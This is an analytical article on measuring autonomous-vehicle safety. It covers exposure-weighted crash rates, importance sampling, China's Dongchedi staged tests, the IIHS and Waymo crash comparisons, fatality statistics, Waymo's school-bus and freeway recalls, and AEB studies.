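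Under these rules, the Santa Monica collision might not have counted in Waymo's favour. The car and the modelled human both hit the child, so they would tie on collisions. The car would do better on serious injuries only if the estimated risk was at least 1.5 per cent at the modelled human's 14 mph and below that at the car's 6 mph. Otherwise they would tie on that too, even though the 8 mph difference would matter to the child.

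### From test scores to a crash rate

To turn test scores into a crash rate, one needs to know how often a car meets each kind of conflict, which engineers call its exposure. If λᵢ is the number of conflicts of type i per million miles, and qᵢ is the chance that the ADS crashes in one, then

crashes per million miles = λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + … + λₙqₙ

Staged emergencies can be used to estimate q, but λ has to be estimated from real-road driving. Two systems with the same test score can therefore have very different crash rates, and the same system can have very different crash rates in two cities.

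Suppose that systems A and B take a test with equal numbers of pedestrian and vehicle conflicts. A crashes in 20 per cent of the pedestrian conflicts and 5 per cent of the vehicle conflicts, while B crashes in 5 per cent of the pedestrian conflicts and 20 per cent of the vehicle conflicts. Both therefore crash in 12.5 per cent of the test conflicts. On the road, each car meets 6 vehicle conflicts per million miles in both a suburb and a city centre, but it meets 1 pedestrian conflict per million miles in the suburb and 8 in the city centre.

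| System | Share of test failed | Crashes per million miles, suburb | Crashes per million miles, city centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| B | 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.60 |

A crashes almost four times as often in the city as in the suburb, although it drives no worse there. It is safer than B in the suburb but less safe in the city. The conflict numbers are invented, but the eightfold increase is plausible. Waymo's test cars encountered 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Chandler, and 17 times as many people on scooters or skateboards who passed close and fast.

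*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) calls the risk in a single scenario microscopic and the average risk a system poses to society macroscopic. The test scores for A and B are microscopic, and the crash rates in the table are macroscopic. The same calculation would work for serious injuries, with q as the chance that a conflict ends in one.

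Exposure depends on the driver as well as the city, since a more cautious car has a lower λ. Human drivers' λ can't simply be reused for an ADS, because an ADS may leave larger gaps, take different routes or brake in ways that surprise the people behind it.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Simulating ordinary traffic and waiting for a crash would avoid the need to sort conflicts into types, but it wastes nearly all of the computing time. Importance sampling is a standard way round this. Engineers run dangerous cases far more often than they occur, then give each crash a smaller weight to make up for it:

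estimated crash probability = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. p(xᵢ) is how often case xᵢ occurs on the road, and g(xᵢ) is how often the engineers choose it.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian is severe, and that the ADS crashes in 20 per cent of severe encounters and never in mild ones. The true crash probability is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If engineers run 1,000 encounters sampled at their natural frequency, they have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no crash. If they instead make half of the 1,000 runs severe, they can expect 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true probability. Without importance sampling, they would need about 555,000 runs to get an equally precise estimate.

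Leaving out the weights would give a crash probability of 10 per cent, 500 times too high. For the same reason, one can't read a crash rate directly from a set that engineers have filled with emergencies.

Importance sampling works well if the engineers already know where the danger lies, but it can be badly wrong if the ADS fails in situations that look harmless. If one of the 500 mild runs had unexpectedly ended in a crash, the estimate would have risen from 0.0002 to about 0.0022, eleven times as much, because mild encounters have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. With slightly different luck, the engineers would have missed that crash and kept the lower estimate.

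In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues published a well-known version of this idea in *Nature*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to matter, then reweighted the results. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The speed-up made it practical to simulate rare crashes, but calculating the weights still required data on how real drivers behave.

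Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, try to do without those driving records, which they argue are expensive and usually incomplete. They measure the share of all possible scenarios in which a car would crash, giving each scenario the same weight. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, they reduce every road to at most three lanes and six nearby road users. They represent a crossing pedestrian as a vehicle that changes lanes without moving forwards. The method seems reasonable for car-following, and they used it to rank the adaptive cruise control of six production cars. It is crude for a child running across a road, because it counts a collision whenever the car and the child overlap along the lane, even if the child has nearly left the lane.

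Zhou and colleagues also argue that for highly automated cars, their method ranks systems in nearly the same order as crash rates would. That can't be true of systems A and B, because their crash rates rank them in opposite orders in the two places, while a measure that ignores exposure gives the same order in both. The method may be useful for finding a system's weak spots, or for comparing cars when one is better at everything.

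### Unknown exposure, missing scenarios and simulation error

Exposure is hard to measure because the conflicts that matter are rare. Suppose a company has driven 5 million miles and met one kind of conflict four times. Its best estimate of exposure is 0.8 per million miles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.0. Even if a billion simulated runs gave the exact value of q, the upper limit for the crash rate from that kind of conflict would still be about nine times the lower limit. When Waymo prepared for San Francisco, its cars met too few real conflicts to estimate exposure directly, so the company counted pedestrians as a rough guide to how often conflicts with them would happen.

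Scenarios that nobody thought of are a more serious problem, because leaving them out effectively sets their exposure to zero. Waymo checked for them using its road tests. Engineers simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over from the ADS, and reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the ADS was the responder. The scenario set did not cover 106 of them (25 per cent). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a new way. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases.

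Waymo took the result as a sign that its set already covered most conflicts. It did, but a crash rate calculated from the original set would have left out the source of a quarter of these collisions. The additions fixed the gaps that Waymo found. Measuring how many remained would take a fresh batch of events, but a rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate from the first batch. It says that the chance of the next event being of a new kind is about equal to the share of events that were the only one of their kind. If 40 of the 419 events had been the only one of their kind, about one in ten new events would have been of a kind not in the first batch.

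In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. Evasive steering prevented 81 per cent of the collisions and cut the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with braking alone. The reported 100 per cent coverage applies only to the hazards and ranges they chose for that one junction. The 81 per cent also depends on the cases they chose, and would probably have been lower with more runs on slippery roads.

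Simulation error affects the value of q itself. Waymo repeated about 70 of its scenarios on a track with the same software. It required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and to place the car level with or ahead of its real position in most runs. This check guards against a simulator that brakes better than the real car, but it works only with soft targets such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, and more than half of the scenarios involved vehicles. Comparing total collisions also lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Waymo found that repeating the whole evaluation changed the collision scores by no more than about 1.5 per cent in nearly all cases, which shows that the simulator is consistent but not that it is accurate.

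The other road users have to be realistic as well. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared real crashes with those generated by two earlier testing programs. Real drivers mostly braked harder as the impact approached, while the simulated ones mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. An ADS that fails against such simulated drivers may have failed in a situation that no real driver would create. The team's own program, CrashSim, imitates real drivers more closely, and they used it to build more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes.

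They also matched the mix of crash types to American crash statistics. This is more realistic than an arbitrary mix, but the statistics include only conflicts that ended in a crash. If human drivers nearly always avoid crashing in a certain kind of conflict, it will be rare in the statistics however often it happens. An ADS that handled it badly would then get too good a score.

A set of only emergencies also can't show how often a car brakes when nothing is wrong, and such braking may cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues use these false alarms as their main example in a review of ways to reduce test driving on real roads. They found that every method had gaps and that none could fully replace road driving. This conclusion is more credible because Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from less road testing, funded the work.

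### Dongchedi's televised tests

In July 2025, Dongchedi, a car-information platform backed by ByteDance, closed real roads and ran popular models through 15 simulated accidents. Many people in China saw the results, which were treated as a ranking of the cars. The cars had driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake but need a human to supervise them, so the results are weak evidence about an ADS such as Waymo's. They are still a good example of what a small number of runs can show.

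Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six motorway scenarios. In one, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a stopped car. In others, the test car met roadworks, an unlit vehicle across two lanes at night, or a model boar crossing the road. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes the nine city scenarios that followed, which included dummy children running out from behind scooters, a car reversing into the road and a simple U-turn.

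Most systems did badly. *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (ChinaEVHome, 2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24 per cent) and 103 of 233 city runs (44 per cent), or 35.3 per cent overall. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) gives Dongchedi's own average as 35.74 per cent, which may come from averaging over scenarios instead of runs. The "216 crashes" in some headlines is wrong. That figure is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, but there were only 183 motorway runs, and the cars passed 44 of them.

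The number of runs was smaller because some cars were too damaged to continue, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder tests. Scores of 2 out of 5 and 2 out of 6 therefore come from different sets of tests. In the city, passing also required more than avoiding a crash. Electrek reports that every car avoided hitting the broken-down vehicle on the roundabout, yet lists that test among the Tesla Model 3's failures.

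The motorway scores show how little we can learn about one car from six runs. The intervals below treat each run as an independent draw from a larger population of similar emergencies, which makes the test look more informative than it is.

| Car | Motorway scenarios passed | 95% confidence interval for its pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Tesla Model X | 5 of 6 each | 36% to over 99% |
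| Aito M9 | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |
| Aito M7 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Aito M8 | 1 of 6 | under 1% to 64% |

Two identical cars that each had a 40 per cent chance of passing each scenario would get different scores 77 per cent of the time. It would take about 130 runs of each car, by the formula used earlier, to tell one that passes half of such emergencies from one that passes a third. The order of the cars in the middle of the table is therefore mostly due to chance. The M9, which has Aito's most advanced system, failed a night-time test with a parked truck that the cheaper M7 passed. Each car had only one run, so the difference could be real or due to luck.

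Tesla's lead on the motorway is harder to attribute to luck. Its two cars passed 10 of their 12 runs, while the others passed 34 of 171, or 20 per cent. If every car had the average 24 per cent chance of passing a run, both Teslas would pass 5 or more runs each only about once in 70,000 tries. A few runs can therefore distinguish a very good result from many poor ones. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had some grounds, at least for these scenarios, for claiming that Tesla had achieved "the top results in China" (quoted in TechNode, 2025).

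Tesla's lead was smaller in the city. The Model X passed eight of the nine scenarios, but the Model 3 passed only five and finished behind several other cars. Great Wall's Wey Lanshan dropped from among the best on the motorway to among the worst in the city. As with systems A and B, the choice of scenarios can change the ranking. Repeating each run ten times would show how consistent a car is, but the ranking would still depend on which 15 scenarios Dongchedi chose.

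The car makers said little against the method. Luo reports that Aito and its Huawei-backed alliance acknowledged the test but declined to comment, and The East is Read's *Don’t Fear Tesla’s Lead* adds that NIO did the same. A manager at GAC Toyota pointed to its bZ3X, which had passed seven of the nine city scenarios. Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president, said rankings were "not the focus". A manager at Voyah, which had no car in the test, thought the test had exposed industry-wide weaknesses and called for mandatory national standards.

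Bloggers and other critics raised the detailed objections. Some suspected that testers had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors, which the published accounts neither prove nor rule out. Dongchedi said it had tested every car under the same conditions with one attempt per scenario, but Electrek describes a Model 3 that got a second attempt after driving into a cycle lane on its first.

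Another complaint was that the cars had approached the emergencies at different speeds and following distances. The comparison was unfair if the testers chose these, but if each car's software did, making them equal would have hidden a real difference in how the cars drive. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that cars were following too closely before they crashed, and in the scene with the children, some cars slowed down before anyone ran out. In a fair test, each car would choose its own speed and following distance within the law, and the testers would publish them with the result.

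Critics also said the scenarios were too extreme to reflect ordinary driving. Drivers rarely meet a boar or an unlit wreck, so this is a good objection to treating the 24 per cent as a crash rate. It is a weaker argument against staging such scenes at all, because a system that has to cope with emergencies needs to be tested in them.

Other tests can rank cars differently. *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, reports that when the British magazine *Auto Express* tested the assistance systems of seven popular cars, Jaecoo and Leapmotor came last and Tesla also did poorly. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dongchedi's result, because the tests were 16 months apart and in different markets.

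Dongchedi said it had never meant to rank brands and that its results applied only to the scenarios it had staged. Its stated purpose was to teach drivers the limits of these systems, and even one run per scenario is enough for that. Fifteen models passed none of their motorway scenarios. If a car fails six out of six, its true pass rate in such emergencies is very probably below 40 per cent. In the city test, 11 of the 26 cars hit the dummy children. These few runs are enough to conclude that the people in those cars should keep watching the road.

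## What do the records of real driving show, and what can they hide?

A self-driving car's crash rate on real roads depends partly on how often it gets into trouble in ordinary driving, which staged emergencies can't show. The rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because, for years, companies had to report scratches that most drivers would never mention to the police.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison

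The best independent comparison is the July 2026 study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger at IIHS, a research group that American insurers fund. It uses crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when NHTSA's order required companies to report any contact with a self-driving car. By contrast, human drivers in California and Texas generally have to report damage only above $1,000, and over half of American crashes are never reported to the police.

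Teoh and colleagues dealt with this mismatch by reading the companies' descriptions of each crash. They merged duplicates, reducing 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or with a human driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known name. They accepted an answer if two of the three researchers agreed, and all three discussed the rest.

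They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted every maybe as a yes, which makes the self-driving cars look worse. As a check, they looked in the reports for signs of police involvement, and found them in 68 per cent of the yes cases, 42 per cent of the maybes and 16 per cent of the noes.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Its driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

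| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo compared with humans (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Another vehicle hits from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
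| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The 91 per cent figure is based on only two crashes, but at the human rate there would have been about 22, so chance can't explain the difference. The evidence for the 40 per cent figure is much weaker, since its interval includes zero difference. The study can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers around pedestrians or cyclists.

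The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers decided to count. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the final sample gives 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about gives 0.5, 88 per cent below the human rate. But for Waymo's true rate to equal the human one, the researchers would have to have been wrong about 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected, or nearly half. That seems very unlikely, given how rarely police were involved in the rejected cases.

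The researchers are independent of Waymo, although two of them helped Waymo employees and others write a checklist for studies of this kind. The mileage figures come from Waymo.

### Why the cities differ

Waymo's advantage varied widely between the four cities in the study.

| City | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
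| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means very little because it is based on only two crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

The San Francisco result is based on enough crashes to need an explanation, and the most likely one is geography. The human crash rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, where drivers crash more often per mile. The study therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

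In Phoenix, the error may be in the opposite direction. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, so police records there include smaller crashes. The official mileage for Phoenix also fell by almost a fifth between 2023 and 2024 while crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting, but using the 2023 human crash rate would hardly alter the result.

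### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's own figures cover over five times as many miles. On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced results from 271.3 million driverless miles driven up to the end of June.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
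| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

To build the benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and official mileage from the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The national rates are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the crash rate would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

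The next step adjusts for where in the city the cars drive. Waymo divides the map into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of its own miles driven there. In outline,

benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where wⱼ is the share of Waymo's miles in area j and rⱼ is the human crash rate there. Suppose drivers crash 6 times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs. If humans do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their overall rate is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving there, the right comparison is 5.

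Finally, Waymo raises the injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower, instead of 82. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and also shows a reduction of 82 per cent.

The weighting by area matters much more, at least in San Francisco. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as in the IIHS study, and the two benchmarks nearly agree for Los Angeles. For San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's claim of 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco therefore depends on treating its streets as far more dangerous than the region's average,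 which is reasonable for a service concentrated in the dense city. With the IIHS rate, adjusted in the same way for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 64 per cent.

Waymo's advantage over its benchmark varies by crash type. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where it predicts 404. By Waymo's criteria, the collision with the child in Santa Monica should be one of the seven. The advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo, as happened in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle cases that IIHS counted.

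### Empty cars and average drivers

Waymos often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good answer, and the pedestrian figures also don't depend on whether anyone is in the car.

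The other common objection is that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues write that beating this benchmark doesn't make a self-driving service "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for drivers like NIEON, its model of an attentive human, because nobody knows how many miles people drive that attentively.

We can still set rough limits on how much empty cars and bad drivers skew the comparison. If Waymo's cars were empty for half their miles, counting only the occupied miles would double the injury rate to 1.34 per million, still 64 per cent below the benchmark. If removing bad drivers halved the benchmark instead, the reduction would also be 64 per cent. With both changes it would be 29 per cent, and it would disappear only if the benchmark also left out every unreported human crash. Those assumptions are very harsh, so Waymo's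 cars are probably safer than sober, attentive drivers too, but the size of that advantage is much less certain than the 82 per cent figure.

The age of the cars doesn't explain the difference either. In a study of 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021.

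Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could cancel some of their benefit by adding traffic. On Waymo's figures, however, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

### How many miles a claim needs

Injury crashes are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but deaths are too rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do.

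Suppose that a fleet's true rate is R deaths per mile, and that deaths happen independently. The chance that it drives N miles without a death is then

P(no deaths) = e^(−RN)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below R, the fleet has to drive so far that a perfect record would have at most a 5 per cent chance at that rate. Setting e^(−RN) to 0.05 gives

N = −ln(0.05)/R ≈ 3/R

The American rate that Kalra and Paddock used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that gives about 275 million miles. The same formula shows why researchers usually study less severe crashes:

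| Outcome | Human rate, per million miles | Miles without one needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

One death raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent takes far more driving. It requires a record of about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root, and (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the average American rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

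A large safety improvement takes fewer miles of driving to detect than a small one. If a fleet's true fatality rate were 80 per cent below the national rate, 578 million miles would give an 87 per cent chance of showing that its rate was below average.

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average American driving would produce about 3.0 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At 1.2, roughly the national rate in 2024, it would produce 3.3. So even with no deaths, Waymo would have driven barely enough miles to claim a lower death rate than average.

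At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla ran into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. Neither Waymo initiated the crash.

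Other drivers caused these deaths, but leaving them out of the self-driving figures alone would distort the comparison, because the human figures also include many blameless drivers.

The national rate isn't a good standard here, because it counts deaths instead of the vehicles involved and includes freeways and country roads. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. If they were in only two, the probability of seeing two or fewer at the human rate is about 6 per cent. A third crash would raise the probability of seeing so few to 15 per cent. The record so far suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but doesn't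 establish it, and Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to publish a separate rate for deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58. Allowing for chance in so small a number, the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent. Both fatal crashes appear to meet the criteria for this category, so they are probably two of the three. A fleet involved in so few serious crashes very likely has fewer deaths as well, but how many fewer is still a guess.

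### School buses

A fleet of cars can have a low crash rate and still repeat a dangerous mistake. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its first investigation on 17 October, says the investigation was prompted by media reports of a car in Atlanta that had gone around a stopped bus. NHTSA did not find the incident in its crash data because no crash had occurred.

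According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the fault came from a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault and reported no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

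Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient. The district's count later reached 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

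One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistance agent a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. So the update may have fixed the fault it targeted while the cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

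Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing of 6 November 2026, which opened query RQ26006 into the fix, as describing "a large number of reported incidents". The published version hides the total. Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that the problem continued. It doesn't show that the problem got worse, because the original fault lasted only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

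Koopman has estimated that Waymo's cars do worse than human drivers around stopped school buses, while Waymo has claimed that they do better. Human drivers set a low standard. In the January incident, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how often the driver was free to pass. A car waiting behind another cannot pass the bus, so counting every vehicle in the queue would make the drivers look more careful than they are.

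None of these incidents affected Waymo's crash rate, because apparently none ended in a collision. The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the passes were safe. By the same reasoning that gives 275 million miles for deaths, 23 passes without a collision rule out only a risk above about 12 per cent per pass. If the real risk were 1 in 1,000 per pass, the cars would have a 95 per cent chance of passing 50 buses without hitting anyone, and the practice would still be unacceptable.

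### Freeways and crashes without contact

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because, the company says, it has driven too few freeway miles to calculate a separate rate. In a recall report filed with NHTSA (2026), Waymo described problems around freeway construction zones that led it to restrict freeway driving. It updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

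In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic.

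Waymo then issued two more recalls, for driving in closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, although The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. As with the school buses, a crash rate would not have revealed the problem, even if Waymo's figures had included freeways.

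Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count towards Waymo's rate. The police data don't list untouched vehicles either, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But if self-driving cars cause more of these crashes than people do, neither set of figures would show it.

### Old miles and new software

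A person's driving changes slowly, but Waymo can change how thousands of cars drive in a few weeks. About 82 per cent of Waymo's miles were driven after the IIHS study ended, so the study is mostly evidence about software the company no longer uses. Its result still agrees well with Waymo's later figures, which suggests the advantage has lasted through many updates.

Waymo's own rate combines every driverless mile it has driven. Waymo correctly argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing them into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each to compare. But the combined rate also changes slowly after a bad update. Suppose a new release doubled the injury rate over the next 10 million miles. The fleet would have about 13 injury crashes in those miles instead of 7, yet the rate over all miles would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70, still 82 per cent below the benchmark.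 In those 10 million miles alone, 13 or more crashes would happen by chance only about one time in 50 if nothing had changed. For common outcomes, Waymo now drives enough to publish rates for each recent period alongside the total.

### Tesla, Zoox and the missing miles

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, and most of those companies have published too little to calculate a comparable crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 53 incidents involving Zoox in their final sample and judged that people might have reported 10 of them to police. Those 10 crashes would give a rate of 5 per million miles if Zoox had driven 2 million miles, which is higher than the human average, but only 1 per million if it had driven 10 million, which is lower than Waymo's rate. Many of Zoox's cars also had a human supervisor on board, so even a rate based on the correct mileage might not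 reflect the safety of its driverless service.

The share of a company's incidents that were serious is also a poor measure of its safety. The researchers judged that about 19 per cent of Zoox's incidents and 18 per cent of Waymo's were possibly worth reporting to police, but one company could have the same share as another and ten times as many crashes per mile.

Tesla began carrying passengers in its Austin robotaxis in June 2025, after the study period ended. It also publishes too little mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate. Its figures for cars with driver assistance can't be used instead, because a human supervises those cars and can prevent some crashes.

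Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had parts blacked out, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Reading hundreds of reports by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow. The researchers recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and place, listing driverless and supervised miles separately.

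## Do cars that do well in emergency tests crash less on the road?

Staged emergency tests give results within weeks, while a useful crash record takes years to build up. If good test results reliably meant fewer crashes, nobody would have to wait for the record. The best evidence comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB), a feature of ordinary cars that detects a likely collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. IIHS began scoring AEB on a test track in 2013. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds now have it. Researchers can therefore compare track results with millions of crash reports, which they can't yet do for self-driving cars.

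### What AEB does on the road

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and car makers that the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs. Its 2025 paper, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, linked equipment records for 98 million cars to police reports from 16 states. The study had no data on how far each car had driven, so it compared two kinds of crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) should make a car less likely to hit the vehicle ahead, but should hardly affect how often another vehicle hits it from behind. The number of times cars were hit from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much they drove in traffic.

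| Cars | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

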